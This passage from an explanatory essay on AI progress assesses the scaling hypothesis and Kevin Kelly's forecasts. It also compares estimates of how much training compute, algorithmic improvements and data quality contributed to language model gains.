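A lower loss means that a model predicts text better, but we can't tell from the loss what else the model will be able to do. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the essayist Gwern Branwen makes the stronger claim that general intelligence needs little more than simple neural networks and learning algorithms, given varied enough experience and enough scale. On this view, the networks should keep becoming more intelligent as computation grows, without anyone designing each new ability.

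The main evidence in 2020 was GPT-3, an OpenAI language model with 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as its predecessor. OpenAI had trained it only to predict text, but given a few examples in its prompt, it could do some arithmetic, translate from English and unscramble anagrams. Gwern's explanation is that a large network contains many possible ways of predicting the data. Memorizing sums works at first, but internet text contains far too many to memorize, so eventually the simplest way to predict them all is to learn to add.

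Gwern's scaling hypothesis goes well beyond Kelly, who wrote in 2014 that deep learning alone was not enough for complex logical thinking. It is also harder to test than a scaling law. In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) distinguish a weak version, in which error falls as a power law of compute, from a strong one, in which new abilities emerge unexpectedly as error falls. They argue that evidence could refute only the weak version, because the strong one does not specify which abilities will appear or when. The objection is fair, although AI progress since 2020 has gone much as Gwern expected.

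### How Kelly's forecasts turned out

Kelly's general forecast that AI would keep improving was correct, but he later qualified it. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kelly (2017) wrote that AI's inputs were growing exponentially but its performance was not. The scaling laws partly support this, since doubling a model's parameters lowers the loss by only about 5 percent. However, a small drop in loss can matter a great deal in practice. Chinchilla's predicted loss was only 0.05 lower than Gopher's, yet it scored nearly eight points higher on MMLU.

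Kelly's figure of a hundredfold increase in computing over ten years was far too low, at least for the largest models. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year over the last decade, or roughly a millionfold in total. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, because Kelly meant all of Google's computing and the estimate is for single training runs by any developer. Cheaper hardware alone, at 1.5 times a year, would have brought a nearly sixtyfold increase in ten years, which is not far from Kelly's figure. He did not foresee how much more companies would spend.

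AI did not replace search as Google's main product by 2024. In 2014 Kelly put search at 80 percent of Google's revenue. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported 2024 revenue of about $350 billion, of which about $198 billion, or 57 percent, came from "Google Search & other," its category for search advertising. The distinction between AI and search was already blurring, though, because Google had begun to place AI-written summaries above its search results.

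Nobody can check Kelly's prediction that 99 percent of the AI people dealt with would be narrow specialists, because it included indirect encounters, and people meet spam filters and product recommendations all day without noticing. But his reasoning has held up badly. In 2017 he argued that a general-purpose mind could not outperform specialized ones, because engineering always involves trade-offs. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes general-purpose systems that write code, create images and answer expert-level science questions. At least 700 million people were using the leading systems every week. GPT-3 could already translate in 2020, though Kelly had used translation as an example of a job for a specialist.

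Kelly also expected two or three large companies to dominate, because of feedback from users. The cost of training, which Brooks worried about, has contributed at least as much to concentration. But Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of their most capable models, so more than three were still competing, though the count doesn't measure their market shares.

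The 2026 report still attributes progress to Kelly's three inputs of computing power, data and better techniques. It adds that improvements increasingly come after pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training. Developers refine models for particular tasks and let them use more computing power to work through intermediate steps before answering. Kelly did not consider that a trained network might give better answers if it computed for longer.

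## How much each factor has contributed

Kelly named three causes without saying how much each contributed. To compare them, researchers need a common unit, and most use training compute. If a new method reaches the same performance as an old one with a quarter of the FLOPs, its compute-equivalent gain is 4. Multiplying a model's actual training compute by this gain gives its effective compute, which is the compute the old method would have needed to match the model's performance. For example, a model trained with 10²⁰ FLOPs and a gain of 4 has an effective compute of 4 × 10²⁰ FLOPs.

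More computation raises effective compute directly, and better algorithms raise it through the gain. Kelly's third factor, data, contributes in both ways. The amount of data counts as training compute, and its quality counts as a gain because a model can learn the same things from less text if the text is better. Many estimates cannot separate this gain from the gain due to better algorithms. Most of the estimates also start in 2012 or later, so they measure only the progress since the breakthrough that Kelly was explaining.

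### An estimate for language models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, analyzed about 230 models from 2012 to 2023. They modified Hoffmann's scaling law by assuming that parameters and training tokens both became more effective by a constant percentage each year, then estimated the rate of improvement by fitting this formula to the models' published results. They found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023. Training compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so effective compute grew about 22 billion-fold.

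Since the two factors multiply, we can compare them by their logarithms, which add. Compute contributed a factor of a million (10⁶) and algorithms a factor of 22,000 (about 10⁴·³), so compute accounts for 58 percent of the growth and algorithms for 42 percent. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, put the growth in compute at seven orders of magnitude instead of six, which makes the shares 62 and 38 percent.

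These percentages are imprecise because the 95 percent confidence interval for the halving time runs from about 5 to 14 months. Over nine years, those two rates would give gains of about 3-million-fold and 200-fold, so the share of algorithms could be anything from 28 to 52 percent. Ho and colleagues also note that they never observed a gain as large as 10,000-fold between any two models in their data. Most of the millionfold growth in compute came from bigger budgets rather than the cheaper hardware Kelly had in mind.

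Kelly's thesis fits image recognition best. In a 2022 analysis of that field, cited by Ho and colleagues, Erdil and Besiroglu attributed 25 to 70 percent of the improvement to algorithms, 30 to 55 percent to compute and 10 to 30 percent to larger datasets.

Whitfill (2025) argued in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that the method behind the 22,000 figure can credit the wrong factor. The formula assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms in a given year. But some have better algorithms than others, and developers choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their algorithms work. If developers with the best algorithms also train on the most data, the formula attributes some of the algorithms' effect to data and understates algorithmic progress. If they use less data because their algorithms need less, the formula overstates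 progress.

Whitfill found a hint that Ho's group overestimated the rate of algorithmic progress. Experiments that keep the algorithm fixed put the scaling law's exponent for data at about 0.37, but Ho's group estimated 0.04. An exponent that is too low makes algorithms seem to improve too fast, in this case by a factor of about nine. Taken literally, the correction would lengthen the halving time from eight months to six years and reduce the nine-year gain from a factor of 22,000 to about 3. Whitfill calls this only a first-pass argument, because the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho's group attributes the difference to the size of the models in its data. The discrepancy still shows how much the estimate depends on assumptions that nobody can check without experiments.

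### Improvements that depend on scale

Gundlach and colleagues built a small Transformer of 3.6 million parameters with up-to-date components, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the network needed to reach the same loss. Most components made little difference. A newer activation function had a compute-equivalent gain of 1.17, and a newer way of encoding word order had a gain of 1.44. The largest gain, 1.87, came from moving the step that keeps the network's internal values in a steady range.

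Gundlach and colleagues also compared the complete modern network with an LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward. The modern Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute, whereas multiplying the separately measured gains would have predicted 21.7 times less. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would probably run worse than in a Model T because the other parts do not suit it. Replacing one part at a time therefore makes each part look more important than it is. Including published estimates for improvements they could not test, such as better data, brought the total gain to about 76, still almost 300 times smaller than 22,000.

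Experiments with networks of different sizes, up to 29 million parameters, revealed much of the missing gain. The Transformer was 7.9 times more efficient than the LSTM at a fairly high loss, and 29 times more efficient at a lower loss, which takes more compute to reach. The part of the loss above a floor of 1.9 fell in proportion to C⁻⁰·⁰⁹³ for the Transformer and C⁻⁰·⁰⁶⁷ for the LSTM, where C is training compute. With these exponents, the Transformer's advantage roughly doubles each time compute grows tenfold.

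A scale-dependent improvement is one whose compute-equivalent gain grows with training compute. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives multi-query attention, a change to the Transformer that saves memory, as another example. Researchers first tested it in 2019, mainly on small models that had memory to spare, so its benefits were not obvious until models grew.

Gundlach and colleagues then extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, their figure for 2023. At that scale, the total gain since the LSTM is about 3,360:

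| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| From Kaplan's to Hoffmann's balance of model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| All the other improvements included | 2.6 | 12% |

The two scale-dependent improvements make up 88 percent of the reconstructed gain. At 10¹⁶ FLOPs, the total might be only about 20.

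The weakness of this estimate is that it extrapolates from experiments that stopped about five orders of magnitude below the compute levels it describes. Over that distance, a small error in the slope of a curve becomes a large one. When Gundlach's group raised or lowered the difference between the two exponents by 25 percent, the estimated total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. Researchers have also spent far more effort on scaling Transformers than LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The finding that a few changes account for most of the gain is more secure than the total, because it held up when the group varied the exponents.

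If it is right, the 62 to 38 split is misleading. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) gives a hypothetical case in which developers switch from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018 and then only make their models larger. If the Transformer's advantage is ten times greater at the scale of 2025 than at that of 2018, the usual method records a further tenfold gain from algorithms between those years, even though nobody improved one. The result also depends on which models are used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger Transformers that all use the same improvement, which doubles their efficiency. The algorithms seem to get 63 percent better every year when these models are compared with LSTMs, but remain twice as good throughout when the comparison is with ordinary Transformers.

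### How much was data?

Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 estimate, returned to the question in a February 2026 review for Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI. The estimates Ho collected ranged from about 1.1 to 300 times a year, including their error bars. One came from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which combined scores from 38 benchmarks to get about 6 times a year. That result varied from 1 to 50 depending on which family of models was used to work out the effect of compute. Ho's own guess was 10 times a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lay between 2 and 50. Unlike the 2024 estimate, this guess includes the refinement of models after pretraining.

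Ho doubted that better algorithms could explain such a rate. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold gain each year would multiply to about a millionfold, yet their designs are not very different. Besides scale dependence, Ho thought the most likely explanation was better data. The review credits the best argument for this to the researcher Beren Millidge, who pointed out that developers had moved from raw web pages to heavily processed text. Much of that text was written by other models and aimed at the tasks developers care about. Developers were also spending heavily on data. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion.

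Some gains that appear to come from better data come from computation done elsewhere. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that learned from a larger one called BERT. It kept 97 percent of BERT's capabilities with about 3 percent of the training compute, a more than 30-fold gain in efficiency. But the usual accounting leaves out the compute used to train BERT.

Gundlach and colleagues did not test datasets. They estimated from earlier studies that better data gave at most about a threefold gain, which they considered too uncertain to include in their total. They acknowledge that newer datasets could matter more, and cite a September 2026 experiment that compared data and models directly. The experimenters chose one published model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, and used up to 10¹⁹ FLOPs to train small models on combinations of the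 two. The oldest dataset contained only web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest drew on much more of the web and used a trained filter to select the text most likely to improve a model. Losses on different datasets are not comparable, so the experimenters scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice.

Moving from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0, while moving from the oldest recipe to the newest gave 3.7. The experimenters concluded that the two gains are mostly independent, because the sum of a recipe effect and a dataset effect explained 88 percent of the variation in test scores.

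Their compute figures do not fit that conclusion very well. If the gains of 12.0 and 3.7 were independent, they should multiply to about 44. The joint gain was 1.57 times a year, or about 15 over six years, and even the upper end of its error range gives only about 20. This shortfall, a factor of three, is close to the one Gundlach's group found when it combined its separate gains. Both results can be true, because an additive rule can fit most of a grid of scores and still fail for the newest recipe on the newest dataset. Scale could also matter, because a model with both improvements matches the old performance using very little compute, and each improvement may help less at that size. Either way, multiplying the two gains would overstate their joint effect.

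The experimenters warned against concluding that work on models mattered little. They thought its main benefit was making large amounts of compute usable, by preventing training from becoming unstable or running out of memory. A test on small models cannot show this. They also expected careful filtering to matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from both mediocre and good text.

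There is some evidence that data still matters at a larger scale. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that Nvidia trained models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, using nearly 5,000 times the compute of the largest runs in the September experiment. Average scores on ten tests ranged from 53.2 to 60.1 depending on which of three modern datasets Nvidia used. This difference was larger than the gain from the model design change that the paper proposes. The paper does not give the compute-equivalent gain, however, so these results cannot confirm the figure of 12.

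Compute grew much more than either data quality or model design improved. At the rate Gundlach and colleagues use, 4.1 times a year, training compute grew almost 5,000-fold in six years. By comparison, data quality and model design together gave about a 15-fold gain in the September experiment.

The shares look different when measured by how much cheaper it has become to match an old model. Karpathy, who rebuilt LeCun's 1989 network, later released nanochat, which matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it costs about $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, a reduction by a factor of about 600. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests a rough breakdown of that factor: 6 from cheaper hardware, 8 from better data, 5 from better learning algorithms and 2.5 from running the calculations more efficiently. On a logarithmic scale, hardware accounts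 for 28 percent of the reduction, data for 33 percent, and algorithms and engineering together for 39 percent. Of these estimates, this one comes closest to giving Kelly's three factors equal weight, but the breakdown is a guess that fits a known total. It also leaves out the growth in spending, which mattered a lot for the largest models.

### Dividing the credit

How much one factor contributes depends on the state of the others, so better measurements would not settle each factor's share. The September 2026 experiment shows how strong this dependence can be. Suppose the joint gain was 15-fold. If better data came first, it brought a 12-fold gain, and better models added only a further 1.25-fold, which is 8 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale. If better models came first, they brought a 3.7-fold gain, or 48 percent, and better data added a further gain of about 4-fold. Nothing in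 the experiment favors either order.

Ho and colleagues handled this problem with Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over every possible order. For the September figures, this method would attribute 72 percent to data and 28 percent to models. Ho's group attributed 60 to 95 percent of the improvement in language models to larger models and datasets, and 5 to 40 percent to algorithms, depending on which models they compared. Between a 2012 network and a 2016 LSTM, algorithms accounted for about 41 percent of the improvement, but between the same 2012 network and GPT-3 they accounted for only 19 percent. Averaging over all orders is a reasonable convention, but other conventions would give different shares.

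The problem is worse when one factor has no effect without another. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two formulas for an AI's capabilities C, where A is the quality of its algorithms and T is its training compute. In the usual formula, C = A × T, a tenfold improvement in A always raises C tenfold. In the other, C = min(A, T) × T, better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to use them. Suppose A and T both rise from 1 to 10, so that C rises from 1 to 100. If the algorithms improve first, C stays at 1 until compute grows, and compute appears to account for the whole increase. If compute grows first, it raises C to 10 and the algorithms then raise it to 100, so the two appear to contribute equally, with a tenfold increase each.

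The factors can also cause one another. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have developed algorithms suited to large models because compute was growing, in which case compute deserves some of the credit for those algorithms. Ho and colleagues note that the Transformer may have given developers a productive way to use more compute, so some of the credit they assign to scale in their estimate may belong to an algorithm.
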